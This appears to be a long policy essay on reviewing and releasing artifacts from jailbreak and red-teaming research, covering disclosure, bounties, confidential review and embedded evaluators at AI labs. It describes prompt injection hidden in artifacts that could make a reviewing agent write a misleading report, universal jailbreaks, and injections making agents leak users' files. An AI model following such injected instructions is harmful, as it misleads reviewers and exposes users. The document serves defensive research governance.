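People checked very little during the event. The organizers promised to review the winners' logbooks themselves. But the leading participant alone had 363 counted logbooks, about 19 for each day of the event, which is more than anyone could have examined carefully in the time.

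#### Small-scale tests

Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for a full reproduction or full refutation of a claim, and one point for a "toy" reproduction on a smaller scale than the original. The organizers told agents to run a substantial experiment whenever they could and to label anything smaller. However, the scoring gave participants a reason to present a reduced experiment as a full one, and the organizers relied on an automated judge to catch this.

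Funding for computing was also limited. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 in credit to each of the first 750 participants who requested it. If they all used it, the total would be less than $7 per paper examined, though participants could also pay for their own computing.

The organizers let participants substitute a similar open model if the original model wasn't the paper's research contribution, and counted the result as a full reproduction. They did this because access to commercial models, not computing hardware, is the main expense for some papers. The rule would cause particular trouble for red teaming because an attack paper's contribution is usually the attack. A participant could replace the commercial chatbot the paper targeted with an open-weight model and leave the claim about that chatbot untested. Committees that borrow this rule should not let participants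 replace the target model.

### What agents would save

Agents would reduce the 3,000-hour budget by less than the low prices suggest. Suppose setup takes two of the five hours in each review. If an agent succeeds for 28% of the artifacts, it saves about 340 hours across the 600 reviews. Checking its work for 15 minutes per review would take evaluators 150 hours, leaving a net saving of 6% of the budget. With a success rate of 60%, the net saving would be 19%.

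These estimates assume that evaluators use the time saved to finish sooner. They could instead use it for work the current process leaves out, such as reading successful responses or comparing an attack with repeated unmodified requests. That would probably improve the reliability of attack claims more than a smaller committee would.

### Running untrusted code

Evaluators run programs written by strangers, and passing review doesn't mean that a program is safe. Rani and Rossow scanned 1,388 artifacts from the four leading security conferences and got 132,431 warnings of possible weaknesses. Of the selection they reviewed in context, 44.8% were relevant to security. The most widespread warning, which appeared for 611 artifacts, was about unsafe loading of saved data, which can let a manipulated file run commands on the computer that opens it.

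Rani and Rossow were mainly concerned with honest authors whose careless code an outsider could exploit. Their example is a network tool that builds system commands from an address the user enters. This is harmless when researchers type the address themselves, but an attacker could take over a public service built on the same code. Their automated reviewer, SAFE, distinguished security-relevant warnings from the rest with 94% accuracy, so a committee could use a similar tool to decide which warnings to read.

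Evaluators should run artifacts on a temporary machine that holds no personal files or passwords. If the code needs a commercial model, they can use a separate access key with a low spending limit.

AI agents add the risk of prompt injection. Heye and colleagues acknowledge that authors could hide instructions for the agent in a README file or a code comment. They expect this to be rare because it would violate scientific norms. They consider the danger negligible when the agent works in an isolated environment and an expert checks the results.

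That reassurance is weaker for red-teaming artifacts, which may contain hundreds of prompts written to manipulate a language model. An honest team studying prompt injection has to include malicious instructions in its test data, and an agent reviewing the artifact may read them. Isolating the agent limits the damage to other systems, but the instructions could still cause it to write a misleading report. The committee should have a person decide whether to award the badge and require the agent to link each conclusion to saved output that the person can inspect.

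Heye and colleagues also raise confidentiality concerns, since an agent that uses a commercial model sends the submission to another company. If the submission contains an unpublished jailbreak, that company might be the targeted model's developer or a competitor of that developer. A committee could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, or get the authors' permission first.

Red-teaming reviews need arrangements that ordinary artifact reviews don't. Evaluators may have to read disturbing responses, so organizers should describe the material when they recruit and let people decline it. The committee should arrange test accounts with the model provider before sending any jailbreak prompts, so that evaluators don't have to risk their own accounts. If an agent refuses to process the prompts, its report should record a refusal and a person should take over, because a refusal isn't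 evidence that the artifact is broken.

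## Deciding which parts of a jailbreak to release

The files that let a reader verify a jailbreak can also let that reader use it. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* makes sharing mandatory, but the conference's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) exempts attacks that others could misuse before defenses are in place.

The choice is rarely between releasing everything and releasing nothing, because some parts of an artifact help with verification far more than with misuse.

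### What each part adds

The ratings below apply to an attack on a chatbot that people still use, tested with requests like those on public lists, such as asking for a phishing email.

| Part | Value for verification | Value for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Method description | Low: readers can judge the idea but not the success rate | Moderate: skilled people can rebuild the attack |
| Attack code | High: others can rerun the attack and find bugs | High: it makes new prompts for new requests |
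| Working prompts | High while the model is available, lower afterwards | High until the developer blocks them: anyone can paste them |
| Harmful responses | High: other people can judge them again | Low for ordinary requests, severe for weapons |
| Score for each request | Moderate: readers can recompute the total and compare attacks | Very low |

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why the risk differs so much between parts. They consider how much a publication adds to what attackers could already do. The most capable attackers gain little because they could have found the method themselves, and the least capable gain little because they can't apply it. People in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", gain the most. Code widens this zone to include less skilled people, and a finished prompt widens it further.

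Researchers who withhold only one part of a jailbreak usually withhold the prompts, because publishing them would enable the most new attackers. Suppose, in a made-up example, that 1,000 people would misuse a particular jailbreak if they could. Ten of them could invent it, 50 could build it from a description, 200 could run finished code, and all 1,000 could paste a working prompt. Publishing the description would create 40 new attackers, adding the code would create another 150, and adding the prompt would create another 800.

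AI agents are making it easier to turn a description into working code. Fang and colleagues' agents rebuilt eight attacks from the papers alone, with only slightly lower success rates on average. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which turns jailbreak papers into reusable tests, acknowledges that the same process makes attacks easier to repeat in bulk. If everyone in the example who can run code can also get an agent to write it, releasing the description alone creates 190 new attackers, and withholding the code stops none of them.

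For ordinary requests, the saved responses are the best part to release, because a second judge needs the plain request and the model's answer but usually not the prompt that produced the answer. Authors can therefore let others rescore the whole experiment without publishing any working prompts, although rescoring can't prove that the attack produced the responses. Authors should read the responses before releasing them, since a model may repeat part of the prompt in its answer.

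### The case for release

*JailbreakBench* took the most open approach, making its archive public after first sharing the material with leading AI companies. The paper gives three reasons for the public release: the code for most attacks was already available, search engines could find most of the information in the responses, and developers could use the prompts to train safer models.

The argument about search engines is stronger for releasing the responses than for releasing the prompts. The benchmark covers 100 harmful requests, but a reusable prompt may also work on others. The harmlessness of the archived responses is therefore weak evidence that the prompt would elicit only harmless responses to other requests.

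Some evidence suggests that developers acted on the material. *JailbreakBench* reports that the success rate of one archived attack on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after the release, probably because of safety patches. But the companies had already received the prompts privately, so the drop doesn't show that publishing them was necessary.

Researchers who test defenses also benefit, though less from prompts than one might expect. Two months after the benchmark's preliminary release, its developers listed two works that had used the archived prompts and at least six that had used the list of requests. To test a defense with an adaptive attack, a researcher needs the attack code, or at least a description detailed enough to rebuild it.

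Release also makes attacks easier to compare, because researchers can run them on the same requests and score them with the same judge. This benefit lasts longest for open-weight models, because researchers can keep their own copies.

#### Would attackers find it anyway?

People who favor release often argue that determined attackers will find jailbreaks without help. They have a point, because prompts circulate widely outside academic papers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a study that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord.

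A similar argument arose in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that critics should consider all potential wrongdoers instead of only the most capable ones. Most people who might have misused GPT-2 lacked the students' training and could not have rebuilt it.

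A public challenge that Anthropic held in February 2025 gives a rough idea of how rare universal jailbreaks are. Participants tried to get past its Constitutional Classifiers filters and obtain answers at eight levels, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and related topics. The prize for the first universal jailbreak to pass all eight was $20,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. HackerOne reports that four teams passed every level, only one of them with a fully universal jailbreak.

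Determined attackers did succeed, as the argument predicts. But the great majority of participants didn't, although some may have tried only briefly. Publishing the universal jailbreak would have given it to everyone who failed.

Some authors also point out that another team will soon publish the same attack. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of the decision, because every team could say the same about the others. They suggest asking what the author would want the whole field to do.

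### The case for withholding

The main argument for withholding parts of a jailbreak is that release helps people who couldn't have found the attack themselves, and the challenge results support it. Two further arguments are that a flaw in one model often exists in others and that developers can't fix a model as easily as they can patch software.

There is good evidence that jailbreaks developed on one model also work on others, but their success rates vary. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) presents an attack that succeeded on 81% of requests to the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, 79.5% to Llama-3, 66.5% to GPT-4 and 33% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A team that studied only GPT-OSS-20B might have thought its prompts safe to publish, although they also threatened commercial services. A team should therefore try a few of its prompts on other current models before deciding what to release, and tell every developer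 whose model is affected.

The argument about slow fixes holds for retraining, but the provider of a closed model can also add a filter that protects all its users at once. Software vendors often have to wait for customers to install a patch. However, a filter or a round of training may stop the known prompts and miss variations on them. Open-weight models are harder to fix because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

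### What software disclosure can teach

For decades, security researchers have argued about whether to publish flaws. They usually settle on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after an agreed delay. Studies of software give some support to both warning the vendor and delaying publication.

Software vendors release patches sooner when they face public disclosure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, found that vendors released patches almost 29 days sooner under instant disclosure. A later version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, reports that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times.

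Publicity also helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared fully disclosed flaws with those disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more of the potential targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. Limited disclosure therefore delayed attacks, which helped only if defenders used the extra time.

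The strongest evidence against early release comes from Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), which used data from nearly 500 organizations. When someone published exploit code (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) before the vendor had a patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. The organizations also took longer to fix these flaws, an average of 63 days compared with 53.

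Kenna, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, commissioned the report. Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security say they ruled out the other explanations for the earlier attacks, but they tested only two, faster fixes and faster detection. Attackers may already have been using some of the flaws, and those attacks could have prompted someone to publish the code. Cyentia and Kenna also conclude that early exploit code doesn't bring quicker patches. They measured when customers applied patches, while Arora and colleagues measured when vendors released them, so the two results are compatible.

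Together, these studies support telling the vendor immediately, setting a deadline, and keeping working code private until then. The deadline pressures the vendor without giving attackers a head start.

#### Where the comparison fails

A software patch usually removes the flaw, so publishing the details afterward does little harm to people who have installed it. Jailbreaks may never be fixed this completely, because a developer can block every prompt in a paper without removing the underlying weakness. An attacker who has the paper's code can then generate new prompts.

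Jailbreaks also differ from software flaws in who is at risk. When researchers disclose a flaw in a program, its users can install the patch or stop using the program. The victim of a phishing email written by a jailbroken chatbot may never have used the chatbot, and can't protect themselves by updating anything. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The weakness was people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. They tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it.

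That conclusion applies only partly to jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing in 2020 about tools such as text generators, whose misuse no single company could prevent. The provider of a closed model can watch for a jailbreak and respond to it, so in that respect the jailbreak is more like a software flaw than like voice imitation. Jailbreaks of open-weight models are closer to voice imitation, since nobody controls every copy of the model.

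The software evidence therefore carries over best to the first step, telling the developer. It is a weaker guide to what authors should publish after the deadline, because they can't assume the developer has fixed the flaw by then.

### How recent papers have handled it

Recent jailbreak papers differ in what they release. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) comes with the attack code, the judges, the settings and the list of harmful requests. The team withheld its full database of successful prompt templates because they work on large current models. Outsiders can still rerun the attack, but they can't simply copy templates from the database. This gives only modest protection, because anyone with enough computing power can use the code to make new ones.

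*ADVERSA* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, withholds its successful prompts and the descriptions of two of its harmful objectives. Researchers can ask the author for the full artifacts. The author didn't notify the three companies, reasoning that the general strategies were already well known and the study had found no new technical flaw.

These two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording would help an attacker, it would probably help the developers too, and sending it to them would have taken little effort. Sharing on request also has a drawback for verification, because the author of a result decides who gets to check it.

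### Reporting to developers

Authors who want to report a jailbreak may have trouble finding where to send it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Among the companies that build the models, only 8% had no such channel.

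A company that has a reporting channel may not accept jailbreak reports. Piao and colleagues found 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, and only three treated them as eligible. Among its reasons for rejecting them, Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that people can't reproduce consistently, so authors have good reason to send the saved responses and the number of tries along with the prompt.

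"Out of scope" usually means the company won't pay for a report, but it may still read it. Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 doesn't reward jailbreaks but asks people to email them with enough detail to replicate the problem. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily searchable information, but it may reward flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes OpenAI as saying it runs separate private campaigns for certain kinds of harm.

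#### What the bounties keep confidential

The private programs pay well but restrict publication. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards, and participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications, according to the terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

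Secrecy makes sense for prompts that could extract dangerous biological information. But an agreement that restricts "findings" could also cover the success rate and the number of failed attempts, which are almost useless to an attacker, so a researcher may be unable to publish even the safest parts of an artifact. Anyone who hopes to write a paper should ask before signing whether they can publish overall results, and should keep separate records of any work they did before joining.

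Anthropic's public program is less restrictive. Under its policy, the company supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone else that a vulnerability exists until it has confirmed in writing. The policy doesn't set a deadline for that confirmation or make clear whether the rule covers jailbreaks, which the program excludes, so authors should agree on a date when they report one. Researchers may report similar flaws to other companies, which is important for attacks that work on several models.

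Anthropic has a separate route for reporting the most serious attacks. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invites reports of universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological and other severe threats.

#### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers may also hesitate to report a jailbreak because finding it broke the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They also found no agreement among researchers on whether to publish prompts or when to warn companies. In their experience, some people responded by sharing results only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce. Their evidence came from informal discussions among people who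 had chosen to do this research, so it can't show how common these problems were.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbor. The legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed the company's disclosure rules. The technical safe harbor would protect their accounts through a transparent appeals process or advance approval by an independent body such as a university. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The proposal covers only civil claims, so researchers could still face prosecution if the material they generated was illegal.

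Companies have adopted some of Longpre and colleagues' proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model safety after seeing an early draft of their paper. HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January, which CyberScoop describes as an attempt to get companies to offer protections like those the US Justice Department gives security researchers. But Longpre and colleagues had objected to companies deciding who was acting in good faith, and under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the company still makes that decision.

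Longpre and other researchers followed up in 2025 with a proposal for shared flaw reporting. According to Piao and colleagues, the proposal called for standardized reports, legal protections and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. A relay would be particularly useful for jailbreaks that work on several models, because authors now have to find each company's reporting channel themselves. It would also help companies that build products on someone else's model and have no channel of their own.

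### How much the target matters

A release that is appropriate for one target can be reckless for another. Prompts that work only on a retired chatbot are nearly harmless, so authors can publish them in full. An attack that gets a current chatbot to write insults needs only slightly more caution.

Releasing an attack is riskier when it targets AI agents that act for a user. A prompt injection that makes an agent forward its user's private files harms someone who never tried to misuse the model, so Google's argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session doesn't apply. Authors can demonstrate such an attack in a test environment with invented data and withhold the version that works on a real product.

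Biological weapons are the hardest case. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of them. But Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats this newer model as reaching the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. The trial is therefore weak reassurance about a jailbreak of a current model. It also tested only novices, and more experienced people might misuse a jailbreak too.

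Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when the potential harm is greater, disclosure can do both more good and more damage. The more dangerous a jailbreak is, the more reason authors have to withhold the prompt from the public and to get it to the developer quickly.

### From discovery to publication

Suppose a team finds that its attack succeeds on 32 of 50 requests to a current closed model and plans to submit a paper to USENIX Security in August 2025.

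The team should first save the responses it collected and try a few of the prompts on other current models. It should then report the attack to every affected developer. If the target is an open-weight model, the team should also tell the companies that host it, because they can add filters even though nobody can recall the downloaded copies. For a flaw that affects many organizations, USENIX Security suggests using a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The conference expects authors to disclose flaws as soon as they discover them, and may reject a paper if they waited without a convincing reason.

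Ninety days is a reasonable default for the delay, and the conference calendar allows for it. If the team notifies developers by the submission date of August 26, the 90 days end by November 24, before the public artifact is due on December 11 and the final paper on January 15. A developer that needs longer can ask the team to request an embargo, which would hold the paper until the conference opens on August 12, 2026. The team should check whether the embargo also covers the artifact.

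The team can publish sooner if the developer confirms a fix, and should extend the delay only if the developer explains what it will do with the extra time. If the developer never replies, the team can still publish the low-risk parts on schedule. A quick fix may also make the attack fail before evaluators rerun it, which is another reason to save the responses at the start.

When the delay ends, the team tests the prompts again and decides what to release.

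| Target | Release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Retired model, or an old open-weight one | Everything | Prompts that also work on current models |
| Current model, ordinary requests | Method, code, responses and scores | Prompts that still work |
| Agent with access to other people's data | Method, scores, and code for a test environment | Prompts and code that work on the real product |
| Current model, requests about weapons of mass destruction | General description and overall scores | Code, prompts, responses and detailed requests |

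People can use the code in the second row to make new prompts, but releasing it is still sensible in most cases. Outsiders need the code to find bugs in the attack and to test defenses with it, and a capable attacker could probably rebuild the code from the paper. The option in the last row prevents most public verification, though a committee may be able to inspect the withheld parts in confidence.

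Finally, the team records what it withheld. USENIX Security also requires authors to state whom they told about a vulnerability and what happened. A useful record for this example might look like the one below.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The 18 prompts that still work, out of 32 successful ones |
| Reason | They need no skill to use, and two other current models are also vulnerable |
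| Notified | Three developers, on August 26, 2025 |
| Outcome | One added a filter, one acknowledged the report, one did not reply |
| What readers can't check | Whether these 18 prompts produced the saved responses |
| Proof of what exists | A hash of each withheld prompt, published with the paper |
| Next review | When the target model retires, or after one year |

The hashes let the team show later that it hasn't changed the prompts. The review date matters because the reasons for withholding the prompts stop applying once the affected models have been retired and the prompts no longer work on their successors. The team can then add the prompts to the archive, and readers can check the whole experiment.

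## Reviewing artifacts that cannot be made public

A committee can check a result without making the artifact public. Two reviewers can receive a set of jailbreak prompts in confidence, run them, read the answers and report whether the attack worked. USENIX allows this at its 2026 Security Symposium, where authors who can't publish their files may still apply for the Functional and Reproduced badges.

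### Applying the USENIX rules to a jailbreak

Authors can withhold an artifact only if the paper's reviewers accept their reasons. USENIX lists licensing restrictions, nondisclosure agreements and ethical concerns as possible reasons. Its examples of ethical concerns are interview transcripts and zero-day exploits, which attack software flaws that the vendor hasn't yet fixed.

A jailbreak prompt that still works on a current chatbot resembles a zero-day exploit, because anyone who has it can use it and there is no fix. But authors can't count on a patch to make the prompt safe to release, so they should state what would, such as the model's retirement.

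For the 2027 edition, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) lists "adversarial risk" as a reason not to share artifacts. That reason fits jailbreaks better, but it could cover almost any attack paper. Reviewers should ask which files are dangerous, which current models they work on, and when the authors last tested them.

The exemption covers only the sensitive files. USENIX recommends putting these in a restricted-access archive, such as Zenodo provides, which keeps a permanent record of the files but requires readers to request access. Everything else goes in an ordinary public archive. For a jailbreak paper, the restricted archive might hold the working prompts, and the public archive might hold the attack code, the scoring program, the settings and the score for each request. A team that also withheld its scoring program would break the rules, because that program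 can't be used to attack a chatbot.

Artifact evaluators must treat each submission as confidential during and after the review, and they may not keep any part of it. USENIX expects some artifacts to contain exploits under embargo. Authors whose paper is under embargo must still submit the artifact, but they should warn the chairs beforehand. For 2027, USENIX also asks authors to give the paper's reviewers the private files wherever possible, so the reviewers can see them when judging the reason for keeping them secret.

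When the target is a closed model, running the prompts discloses them to the developer. Authors should therefore report the attack to the developer before the review starts, and reviewers should score the responses with an open-weight judge on their own machine so that no other company receives them. ACSAC's *Artifact Evaluation Reviewer Guide* for the 2026 conference addresses a related risk by letting reviewers use AI coding tools, but not in ways that disclose non-public artifacts.

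ACSAC is stricter than USENIX about badges. An artifact must qualify for the Available badge before it can receive the Functional badge, and for both before the Reproduced badge. A team that publishes nothing therefore gets no badge, even if reviewers reproduce every result. But ACSAC lets authors withhold part of an artifact if they identify and justify what is missing and the public part is meaningful by itself.

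This gives authors a good reason to publish whatever they safely can, but it also means there is no public record when reviewers successfully check a very dangerous attack. USENIX's approach suits red teaming better. ACSAC could get much of the same benefit without changing its badges if it published its reviewers' existing records of whether an artifact meets the technical criteria for each badge.

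### Who can check, publish and block

Outside conferences, AI companies have begun letting evaluators work in their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had admitted staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The table compares these arrangements with those a conference can organize.

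| Arrangement | Who can check | Who can publish the outcome | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted archive | People the authors approve | Those people, if the access terms allow it | The authors, by refusing or not replying |
| Committee-only review | The assigned reviewers | The committee, through a badge | The authors, by not applying |
| Rerun by the developer | The developer | Whoever a prior agreement names | The developer, by declining |
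| Delayed release | Reviewers first, everyone later | Anyone, after the release date | The authors, by not releasing the files |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's team | METR | Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Each assessor, within an agreed scope | The assessors | OpenAI can limit access, redact and request delays |

Delayed release is the best option when a fix is on its way, because everyone can eventually check the result. A conference can set the date when the embargo ends. At USENIX Security 2027, an embargo can give first-cycle authors almost seven months after they submit the final paper to release their artifacts. If the developer can't fully fix the weakness, the authors will have to decide again whether to release them when the embargo ends.

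For most jailbreak papers, the best default is a committee-only review and a restricted archive. People outside the research team check the artifacts, the model's developer can't veto the badge, and later researchers can still request the files. A rerun by the developer is mainly useful when the developer has withdrawn the model and nobody else can run it.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't simply publish its safety evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. METR's team has access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, the company can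 require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

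METR could also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check most of the evidence behind its assessment of research speed. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to provide the unredacted report. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

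A company's formal right to block a report is a poor guide to how much readers will see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the entire review, but the company redacted nothing. They relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, however, so they had fewer confidential details to discuss. Evaluators with deeper access can make better-informed judgments, but readers may have to take more of those judgments on trust.

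#### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets a separate scope for each of the four organizations. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had asked in its September principles for time to fix problems before publication.

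Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), don't let OpenAI remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish information it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

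Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for the work and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish findings.

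Critics doubt that OpenAI gives outside evaluators enough access. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them access like an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

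These evaluators all assess a company's own models and safety work, so a conference can't simply send them a jailbreak paper. But when an attack stops working, someone in their position may be able to learn from the developer's records whether the developer blocked the attack or changed the model for another reason, which an artifact committee can't do. To use this help, a conference would need the company to agree in advance that the evaluator could publish the answer and the date of the change, even if the records stayed secret.

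### How confidential review can fail

USENIX lets authors control access to a restricted archive and sets no deadline for answering requests, so some requests may go unanswered. Authors change jobs or lose interest, and some may not want to help a critic. The reviewers can't supply the artifact either, because they had to delete their copies.

A conference could require a second person to hold access rights, preferably someone at a university or other lasting institution rather than a committee chair, since chairs change every year. This custodian would decide any request the authors hadn't answered within 30 days. The conference could also publish the number of requests and refusals. But the custodian would have to judge whether a stranger is a genuine researcher, and could turn away an honest critic or admit someone who plans to misuse the prompts.

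**Leaks from the committee.** Suppose each person who opens a confidential artifact has a 1% chance of leaking it, carelessly or deliberately. If all 98 members of a committee as large as EuroSys's could open it, the chance of a leak would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^98). With two reviewers, it would be 2%. But if a conference had 40 such artifacts, each opened by two reviewers, the chance that at least one leaked would be about 55% (1 − 0.99^80), so chairs should plan for a leak even if they limit access.

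Reviewers could work on a machine that the chairs control, with downloads disabled and a log of who opened which file. The authors shouldn't run the machine, because the log could reveal the reviewers' names to them. ACSAC tells reviewers to contact the chairs if they find potentially harmful material that the authors didn't describe. These measures don't stop a reviewer from photographing a prompt on the screen. Giving each reviewer a slightly different wording of the prompt would help trace a leak, but rewording a jailbreak may stop it from working.

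Professional evaluators are targets as well, and a volunteer committee is unlikely to have better security than they do. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models in March and used it to run up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it considered both near misses.

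A developer asked to rerun an attack on its own product benefits if the attack fails. To guard against this bias, the committee can hide the earlier results of some controls from the developer, require every raw response, and score the responses itself. The committee and the developer should also agree beforehand that the committee may publish the outcome, including a refusal to take part.

A determined developer could still answer from a system it had already patched. Placing evaluators inside the company makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. In its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR (2025) acknowledged that its own practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

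Keeping artifacts secret can hide flawed experiments as well as dangerous prompts. Carlini could find the bug behind SABRE's results because he had the code. If only two reviewers had seen it, the bug might have gone unnoticed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a broader version of this point about the danger of losing control of AI. She argues that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment.

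The best safeguard is to decide file by file what to keep secret. Publishing the scores, response budgets and results for unmodified requests lets outsiders spot an unfair comparison at little risk. Like METR, reviewers should also publish a note on what they examined and whether their verdict depends on evidence that readers can't see. Reviewers can't report a mistake they failed to notice, so for an important claim the chairs could add a third reviewer who has reason to be skeptical, such as the developer of a rival attack, under the same confidentiality rules.

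### One confidential review, from submission to badge

Suppose a team has an attack that makes a closed model write malicious software. It succeeds on 32 of 50 requests, with one response per request. The successful responses contain programs that anyone could run, so the team considers them too dangerous to release. The team decides to release the attack code, which differs little from published methods.

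The team reports the attack to the developer and submits the paper to USENIX Security. In the paper's Open Science appendix, the team commits to putting the code, judge and settings in a public archive and the 50 prompts in a restricted one. Only the assigned artifact reviewers may see the responses. The team also wants to withhold the score for each request. The paper's reviewers accept the reasons for hiding the prompts and responses, but they see no way to misuse a list of successes and failures, so the team adds the scores to the public archive.

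After USENIX conditionally accepts the paper, the artifact committee confirms that the public files are complete. It also opens the restricted archive and checks the prompts against the team's published hashes.

The team then applies for the Functional and Reproduced badges. It claims that the attack succeeds on 32 of the 50 requests against a named model version, and that only three succeed unmodified. The chairs assign two reviewers who have agreed to read malicious code and give them a machine that can connect only to the model's service.

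Each reviewer reads all 50 saved responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agree that 30 are harmful. The judge had also counted two others as successes, but these contain programs that do nothing. One reviewer then sends the prompts to the same model version, and both read the new responses. This time the attack succeeds on 28 requests. Three of the requests succeed without modification, as the team claimed.

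A result of 28 is 12.5% below the published 32, which would fail a 10% tolerance, but only 6.7% below the corrected 30. The reviewers ask the team to correct the claim before they award the Reproduced badge. The team has already submitted the final paper, so the correction goes in the artifact appendix, and a reader who sees only the paper will still find the old figure of 64%.

The reviewers delete their copies, and the chairs wipe the machine. The committee awards both badges and adds a public note listing the model version, the dates, both reviewers' counts and the files that remain private.

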